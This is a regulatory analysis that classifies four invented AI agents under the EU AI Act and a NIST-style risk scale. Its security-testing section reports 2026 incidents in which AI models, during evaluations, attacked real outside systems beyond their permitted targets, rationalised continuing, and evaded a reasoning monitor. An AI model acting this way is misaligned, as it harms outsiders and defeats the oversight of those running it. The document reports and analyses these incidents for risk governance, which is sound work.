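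Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it covers agents that the AI Act largely does not regulate. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the realistic alternative for much of its work is often no specific accountability. An organisation can also adopt the framework immediately, without waiting for legislators to agree on which agents are dangerous. This is a good reason to use the framework, especially when most of the harm would fall on the organisation itself, but not to rely on it alone when the harm would fall on people outside the organisation.

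Written records can make the director's responsibility more than a formality. If the director signed a document accepting the risk of a leak, a customer's lawyer might later use it as evidence of negligence. That gives the director a reason to restrict the agent, but also a reason to avoid writing anything down. The Texas defence makes avoiding records less attractive because it rewards companies that look for their own violations, but it applies only to the few practices that the Texas law prohibits.

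## Four agents classified under both frameworks

The four agents below are invented. One recruits people, one does office work, one buys supplies and one tests computer security. Each classification describes the agent, then gives its category under the AI Act, its rating by NIST's method, the main duties, and the people who can stop the agent and are accountable for it. The security agent resembles AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

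NIST provides no scale, so the ratings use this one:

| How often | 1: about €1,000, or an inconvenience | 2: about €10,000, or a serious setback for one person | 3: about €100,000, or a setback for ten people | 4: about €1 million, or a setback for a hundred people | 5: about €10 million, or a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: a hundred times a year | 6 Medium | 7 High | 8 Unacceptable | 9 Unacceptable | 10 Unacceptable |
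| 4: ten times a year | 5 Medium | 6 Medium | 7 High | 8 Unacceptable | 9 Unacceptable |
| 3: once a year | 4 Low | 5 Medium | 6 Medium | 7 High | 8 Unacceptable |
| 2: once in ten years | 3 Low | 4 Low | 5 Medium | 6 Medium | 7 High |
| 1: once in a hundred years | 2 Low | 3 Low | 4 Low | 5 Medium | 6 High |

Each cell shows the sum of the likelihood and magnitude scores. Each additional point represents a tenfold increase, so a total of 5 means an average loss of about €10,000 a year, and a total of 7 means about €1 million. The bottom right cell is rated high despite its total of 6 because a death is just as serious when it is unlikely.

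A serious setback is something like losing a job or a good chance of getting one. Equating that with €10,000 is a rough judgement, and an organisation that thinks the figure is too low should change it. The levels might suit a company with a turnover of €100 million, but a corner shop would need much lower ones.

### A recruitment agent

A software firm sells the agent to a recruitment company that fills about 300 vacancies a year. For each vacancy, a recruiter enters the skills and experience required. The agent searches professional networks, job boards and the company's own CV database, ranks the people it finds, and invites the best 20 to an interview. It can read profiles, store notes, send messages and add appointments to recruiters' calendars. It affects the about 6,000 people it invites each year and the many more it finds but does not invite.

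The agent is high-risk under Article 6(2) of the AI Act and point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. The European Commission considers that recruitment begins when somebody looks for potential candidates, even before a formal procedure exists, so the agent is covered even though the people it ranks have not applied for a job. The Commission cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an employer's discriminatory statements about prospective employees unlawful although no formal recruitment procedure was under way.

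The draft guidelines include an example almost identical to this agent, in which a recruitment agency's tool searches social media, job boards and CV databases using a recruiter's criteria, then produces a shortlist. The tool is high-risk and meets none of the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption. Appreciable influence on the hiring decision is enough, even if the tool does not make the decision itself. The invented agent also predicts people's suitability from their personal data, which is profiling and would rule out the exemption by itself.

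#### Recruitment tools with a different result

The provider could sell some of the agent's functions separately, or add others. The European Commission's examples give these results:

| Function | Result in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants' written or spoken answers | High-risk |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, by age or background | High-risk |
| Checks applicants' histories and gives each a risk score | High-risk |
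| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Confirms a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt |
| Proposes interview times and sends reminders | Exempt |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions | Exempt |
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement | Outside the listed use |
| Promotes the company as an employer, without a particular vacancy | Outside the listed use |
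| Helps a jobseeker adapt a CV or find suitable vacancies | Outside the listed use |

The provider of an interview scheduler, which is exempt, has to document its claim to the exemption and register the system, while the provider of a CV-writing assistant, which is outside the high-risk categories, has to do neither.

Some of these boundaries depend on small features. A searchable CV database is exempt, but the exemption would be hard to defend if the provider added a button that put the best candidates first. A system that places an advertisement for nurses on a nursing website falls outside the listed use if it chose the website for its content and any visitor can see the advertisement, but inside it if it shows the advertisement only to nurses under 40.

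A system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the listed high-risk use if the jobseeker controls it and nobody else sees the results. An employment agency's system that recommends vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, although the calculation may be the same. The Commission's distinction makes sense because a jobseeker can ignore a bad recommendation and keep looking, whereas an agency can withhold a vacancy from people who would have wanted it. A provider that sells both versions should classify them separately.

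#### Rating, duties and control

The recruitment company might rate its main risks like this:

| Risk | Before safeguards | Safeguard | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking undervalues a hundred people with career breaks in a year | 3 + 4 = 7, high | Monthly tests with pairs of profiles that differ only in the break | 3 + 3 = 6, medium |
| A message to a work address reveals that someone may be changing jobs | 3 + 2 = 5, medium | The system blocks addresses at the person's current employer | 2 + 2 = 4, low |
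| The agent invites people to interviews for a closed vacancy | 4 + 1 = 5, medium | The calendar rejects interviews for closed vacancies | 3 + 1 = 4, low |

The tests let the company find the ranking error within a month, when it has affected about eight people instead of a hundred, though they do not make the error less likely. The safeguards therefore lower the agent's risk from high to medium.

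From 2 December 2027, the provider will have to meet the design requirements for high-risk systems, carry out its own assessment of the agent and register it. The recruitment company will have to appoint competent overseers and tell people that the agent helps to make decisions about them. Read literally, the duty to tell people also covers those the agent found but rejected, who would otherwise never learn they were considered. The duty to disclose that a message comes from an AI system already applies.

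A public employment service that used the agent would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and will accept comments until 15 January 2027.

A provider that already sells such an agent may have more time. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers an older high-risk system only once its design changes significantly. An agent that gets new tools every few months is unlikely to stay exempt for long, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, so the provider should check the date in the amended Act.

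The recruiter responsible for a vacancy should be able to cancel invitations and change the ranking, and a manager should be able to disable the agent's account. The provider is accountable to the authorities if the ranking is defective, and the recruitment company is accountable if it ignores the provider's instructions or leaves the agent unsupervised. A named director at the recruitment company should accept the remaining medium risk, since the people who bear most of it have no say in the decision.

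### A general office agent

Another firm sells subscriptions to an agent for office work. The agent has a browser, a mailbox and access to shared files. An employer with 200 staff buys it to answer emails and write reports. Later, a manager sets it up to read the CVs for about ten vacancies a year and sort them into "interview" and "reject".

The agent's category under the AI Act depends on how the firm has marketed it. If the firm states on its website and in its contract, manual and demonstrations that customers must not use the agent to assess job applicants, students, borrowers or people claiming benefits, and none of its examples contradicts this, the agent is not high-risk when the firm sells it. Its intended purpose under Article 3(12) then includes no Annex III use.

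The employer changes that purpose when it sets up the CV screening, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system under Article 25(1). The firm clearly ruled out this use, so it would not have to help the employer comply. The sensible course is to stop the screening and buy a product made for recruitment.

Now suppose the provider advertises "one assistant for every department, from accounts to hiring" and excludes high-risk uses only in a sentence in the terms of service. Under the Commission's rule on broad marketing, the agent is high-risk from the start, even for customers who only want help with their email. The employer that uses it to screen CVs is an ordinary deployer.

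| | Careful marketing | Careless marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Category when the firm sells the agent | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Deciding provision | Article 3(12) with Article 6(2) | Article 6(2) and point 4(a) of Annex III |
| Category when the employer screens CVs | High-risk, under Article 25(1) | High-risk, as before |
| Who has the provider's duties | The employer | The software firm |

*Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the Act, classifies the developer of a CV-screening tool as the provider and a bank that uses it as the deployer. This division applies to the carelessly marketed agent, but when the marketing is careful, the employer becomes both provider and deployer, probably without knowing it.

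Careless marketing is likely to burden the firm more than the recruitment duties do. If the firm doesn't exclude any uses in its marketing materials, the intended purpose may also include marking exams, scoring borrowers and deciding on benefits, as long as the agent can do these tasks and customers can be expected to ask for them. The firm would then have to assess the agent for each use.

The employer could avoid the problem by giving the agent less to do. The European Commission exempts systems that only recognise and organise the information in CVs. An agent that enters each candidate's qualifications, languages and years of experience in a spreadsheet could therefore qualify, unless it also records whether the candidate is suitable. If the exemption applies, the employer has not made the system high-risk and so has not become a provider. The duty to register an exemption falls on providers,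 so it is possible that nobody would have to register this use.

The marketing makes no difference to the applicants, who face the same software and the same risk of a mistake. It makes little difference to the NIST rating either:

| Risk | Before safeguards | Safeguard | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads foreign qualifications and rejects ten suitable people per vacancy | 4 + 3 = 7, high | The employer stops the CV screening | No longer applies |
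| It emails a confidential file to the wrong person | 3 + 3 = 6, medium | An employee approves attachments to outside addresses | 2 + 3 = 5, medium |
| It overwrites a shared folder | 3 + 2 = 5, medium | A daily backup that the agent cannot reach | 3 + 1 = 4, low |

The agent is high risk with CV screening and medium without it. If the marketing explicitly excludes CV screening, the employer could even rate the screening as more dangerous, because the exclusion suggests that nobody has tested the agent for it.

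If the employer gives up the screening, its remaining duties under the Act are light. It must help its staff understand AI, and the software firm must design the agent to tell people it is AI when it writes to them. The careless firm still has the full duties of a provider of a high-risk system until it corrects its materials.

An administrator at the employer can stop the agent by withdrawing its access to the mailbox and files. The software firm can suspend a customer that breaks its terms, although it may never learn of the breach. If the screening continues, the employer is responsible for how the system is used. The employer is also responsible for the design if the firm marketed the agent carefully, but if the marketing was careless, the firm is responsible for the design. The employer should decide who may give the agent a new kind of task, because a manager was able to change the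 company's legal position by doing so.

### A purchasing agent

A furniture manufacturer uses an agent to buy screws, packaging, cleaning products and occasional services. The agent reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. It makes about 200 purchases a month, averaging €500 each, or about €1.2 million a year. The account it pays from usually holds about €1 million. Its mistakes mainly affect the manufacturer, but they can also harm suppliers.

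The agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. Buying supplies is not an Annex III use, and the agent is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one. The size of the possible loss is irrelevant to both tests.

Still, some purchases come close to a listed use, because the agent will sometimes hire a freelancer and point 4 of Annex III covers access to self-employment as well as ordinary jobs. The European Commission explains in a footnote to its draft that a system for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. This applies only if the system evaluates the proposal and its use does not amount to selecting or excluding the person.

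If the manufacturer needs photographs for its catalogue, the agent can compare three photographers' quotes by price and delivery date without entering the high-risk category. If it ranks the photographers by their reviews and how quickly they answer emails, it is much closer to evaluating people. The Commission also includes in the high-risk category systems that distribute work among external lawyers according to response times and performance ratings. A manufacturer with a regular pool of freelancers should therefore withhold such ratings from the agent or choose the freelancers itself.

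Checking whether a supplier might go bankrupt is less likely to make the agent high-risk. The Commission excludes credit assessments of companies from the high-risk category, and its draft treats assessments of small business owners the same way if the system uses only business data. The manufacturer should therefore not let the agent look up the private debts of an owner, such as a self-employed carpenter.

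The NIST rating is much less comfortable:

| Risk | Before safeguards | Safeguard | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays forged invoices and empties the account | 3 + 4 = 7, high | The bank pays only approved accounts, up to €10,000 a day | 2 + 2 = 4, low |
| It accepts a three-year contract for €1 million of unwanted supplies | 2 + 4 = 6, medium | Only a manager can accept terms longer than 30 days | 1 + 4 = 5, medium |
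| It forgets a part, and production stops for a day | 3 + 3 = 6, medium | The stock system also warns an employee | 2 + 3 = 5, medium |
| It orders ten times too much | 4 + 2 = 6, medium | An employee approves unusual quantities | 3 + 2 = 5, medium |

The safeguards reduce the average loss from €1.3 million a year, which is more than the agent spends, to €31,000. Most of this reduction comes from the daily limit, which hardly restricts the agent's normal spending of about €5,000 per working day.

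The limit would not stop the agent from accepting the three-year contract with a single email, because accepting a contract moves no money that day. Whether the email binds the manufacturer depends on national contract law, so the manufacturer should tell its suppliers in advance that longer agreements need a manager's signature.

NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident in the incident practices they published in October. If the agent buys a forklift that nobody asked for, the manufacturer should record the purchase as a control incident, even if the forklift is useful. A forged invoice needs a different response because the instruction came from a criminal.

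The AI Act adds little beyond the duties to tell suppliers' employees that they are dealing with AI and to help the manufacturer's staff understand it. Contract, accounting and data protection law apply as they would to a human buyer.

The finance director can stop the payments by asking the bank to block the agent's credentials, which works even if the agent is out of control. Another employee needs to cancel outstanding orders, or suppliers will keep delivering. The manufacturer bears the loss unless its contract with the software provider allocates it differently, and as a company it cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive. The director who approved the agent's spending limits should be accountable for them within the company.

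### A cybersecurity testing agent

A security firm sells tests in which an agent attacks a client's computer systems, with the client's permission, and reports the weaknesses it finds. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose AI model and may work unattended for many hours. The firm does about 100 tests a year, some for hospitals. The agent could affect the client, the client's customers, and anyone else whose systems it can reach.

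#### The incidents of 2026

AI agents can endanger outsiders even during testing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

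In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They were not told which systems they were allowed to attack. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its released products.

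Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. In the most serious case, Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the outside systems were real, and the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own when it realised that its environment was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic repeated the test.

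Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other agents or pursued goals of their own. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out an attack. This offers the security firm little reassurance, because its agent is told to carry out an attack every time. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records and staff for a separate investigation.

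#### Why Annex III does not list the agent

The security firm's agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. Breaking into computers is not a use listed in Annex III, and the Commission could not simply add it, because it does not clearly fit any of the annex's eight areas.

Critical infrastructure is the nearest area, but it covers only safety components. The European Commission distinguishes these from components used solely for cybersecurity, such as a system that engages with attackers to learn their methods. A testing agent should likewise not count as a safety component, even if the client is a water company. This is less certain for an agent that stays permanently inside the company's control network and can stop the pumps, because a component can also qualify if its failure would endanger people's health.

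If the agent also tests employees by sending them fake emails, Article 50 appears to require it to disclose that it is AI, which would undermine the test. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

#### How far the research and testing exclusions reach

Neither of the research exclusions in Article 2 applies to the security firm, because it sells a finished product that tests clients' computers for a fee. In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they are on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

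The exclusion in Article 2(8) more plausibly covers the models in the incidents, because Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check conformity. Anthropic had not planned such a test, so a developer could argue that a simulated exercise remains excluded even if a configuration error connects it to the internet.

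A regulator could reply that the law covers real-world testing because it can harm outsiders, as happened here. That reading fits the purpose of the rule, although the definition favours the developer. The developer's argument would be weaker if someone had deliberately opened the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. A similar test in the EU would look much more like testing in real-world conditions. Either way, Article 2(8) requires excluded activities to comply with other EU law, so it does not excuse a break-in.

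It is also unclear when the period "before" release ends. Developers often use a model themselves long before they sell it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out an argument that this internal use can bring a model within the Act:

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
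2. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose AI model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.
3. The exclusion for earlier testing therefore no longer protects the model, even if no customer can buy it.

Pistillo acknowledges that the question is open. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The first step also requires use in the EU, but a laboratory might use its model only in California.

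Article 2(6) protects developers less than its wording might suggest. Pistillo stresses the word "sole" and notes that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. A company testing a model it hopes to sell will struggle to show that its only purpose is science.

#### The rating

The incidents show how hard it is to estimate likelihood. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs with a break-in, or one in 23,500. At this rate, a firm that runs 100 tests a year would have one break-in every 235 years.

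Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. The model from the most serious incident took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At a 30% rate, the firm would have 30 break-ins a year.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 7,000, and neither fits the firm's agent. The first includes many tests in which nothing tempted the model to leave, and the second consists entirely of tests designed to do so. The firm might assume one break-in a year if nothing prevents the agent from reaching outside systems:

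| Risk | Before safeguards | Safeguard | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into an outsider's system | 3 + 4 = 7, high | A gateway allows only the client's addresses, and a separate check confirms this before each run | 1 + 4 = 5, medium |
| It interrupts a hospital's live systems, and a patient dies | 2 + 5 = 7, high | It attacks a copy, and an engineer supervises any live test | 1 + 5 = 6, high |
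| It exposes the weaknesses it has found | 2 + 4 = 6, medium | It sends its findings to storage that it cannot read | 1 + 4 = 5, medium |

The agent remains high risk, so a director should have to approve each test for a hospital. The firm could lower the rating to medium by refusing such clients, but hospitals need security tests too, and another firm might be less careful.

The gateway needs the second check because the 2026 incidents began with a barrier that people wrongly believed was working. Before each run, the test computer can try to contact a harmless outside address and cancel the run if it gets an answer.

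NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. In Anthropic's reruns, one model attacked much less often when it encountered signs that it had no authorisation. The model from the most serious incident was harder to deter, so the firm should write clear instructions but not lower its risk rating because of them.

#### Duties on the model's developer

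The security firm has few duties under the AI Act. If the model has systemic risk, its developer has heavier duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks. According to Pistillo, Article 55 and the accompanying code of practice apply throughout a model's life, including development before release. The developer of a model on the EU market could therefore hardly ignore what the model did in earlier tests, even if the exclusion covered those tests.

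*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers took effect two days later. In late August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, the Commission's first regulatory step under the Act.

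In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know:

- how many incidents there were;
- where they affected the EU;
- how the companies have changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- what lies behind reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

Anthropic's own results give a reason to ask the last question. One monitor that Anthropic tested reads a model's reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour. It would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning made the environment look simulated.

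These requests for information do not establish that either company broke the law. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) lists further Commission powers to examine models, question staff and order changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers ask the Commission to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding rules depend on what developers report about themselves. The incidents partly support that objection, since Anthropic missed the fourth one in its first search and found it only later.

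#### Who can stop the agent and who answers

The engineer in charge of a test should be able to close the gateway, which stops the attack whatever the agent is doing. The client needs a phone number to call to have the attack stopped. The model's developer can cut off the firm's access, but it may not notice a problem until much later.

The security firm answers to its client under their contract, and may have to answer to outsiders under computer crime and negligence laws. The developer answers to the Commission for the model. A company whose systems the agent enters by mistake has no claim under the AI Act and would have to rely on national law. The firm's records should assign different people to define a test's permitted targets and to check the gateway, because one tired engineer could get both wrong.

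### Comparing the results

| Agent | AI Act | NIST-style rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | High-risk: Article 6(2) and point 4(a) of Annex III | High; medium with safeguards |
| General office | Careful marketing: not high-risk until the employer screens CVs. Careless marketing: high-risk from the start | High with CV screening; medium without it and with safeguards |
| Purchasing | Not high-risk: no Annex III use | High; medium with safeguards |
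| Security testing | Not high-risk: no Annex III use; separate duties for the model's developer | High, even with safeguards |

Choosing people for jobs carries serious risk under both frameworks. An error in the recruitment agent's ranking can harm many people who cannot see the error or protect themselves from it, and this harm is relevant under both frameworks. An agent that only books meeting rooms would clearly be low-risk under both.

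The two frameworks classify the purchasing agent differently because they cover different harms. Annex III is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while a NIST rating also includes the company's own financial losses. The legislators had good reason to leave those losses out. The manufacturer chose the agent, would pay for its mistakes and can ask its bank for a spending limit, whereas a rejected job applicant can do nothing comparable.

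Monthly tests reduce the recruitment agent's risk rating from high to medium, but its legal category stays the same because its purpose has not changed. The office agent's provider can change its legal category by rewriting a website, without making the software any safer. An organisation that used only the rating or only the legal category could therefore miss a legal duty or a serious danger.

The disagreement about the security agent is the hardest to justify. Its NIST rating is the worst of the four, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the test. The argument that a company can look after its own money does not apply to them. The Act's rules for models with systemic risk fill part of the gap, but they apply to the company that developed the model. The security firm decides which systems the agent may attack and whether anyone checks the gateway, and the Act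 gives it no high-risk duties for those decisions.
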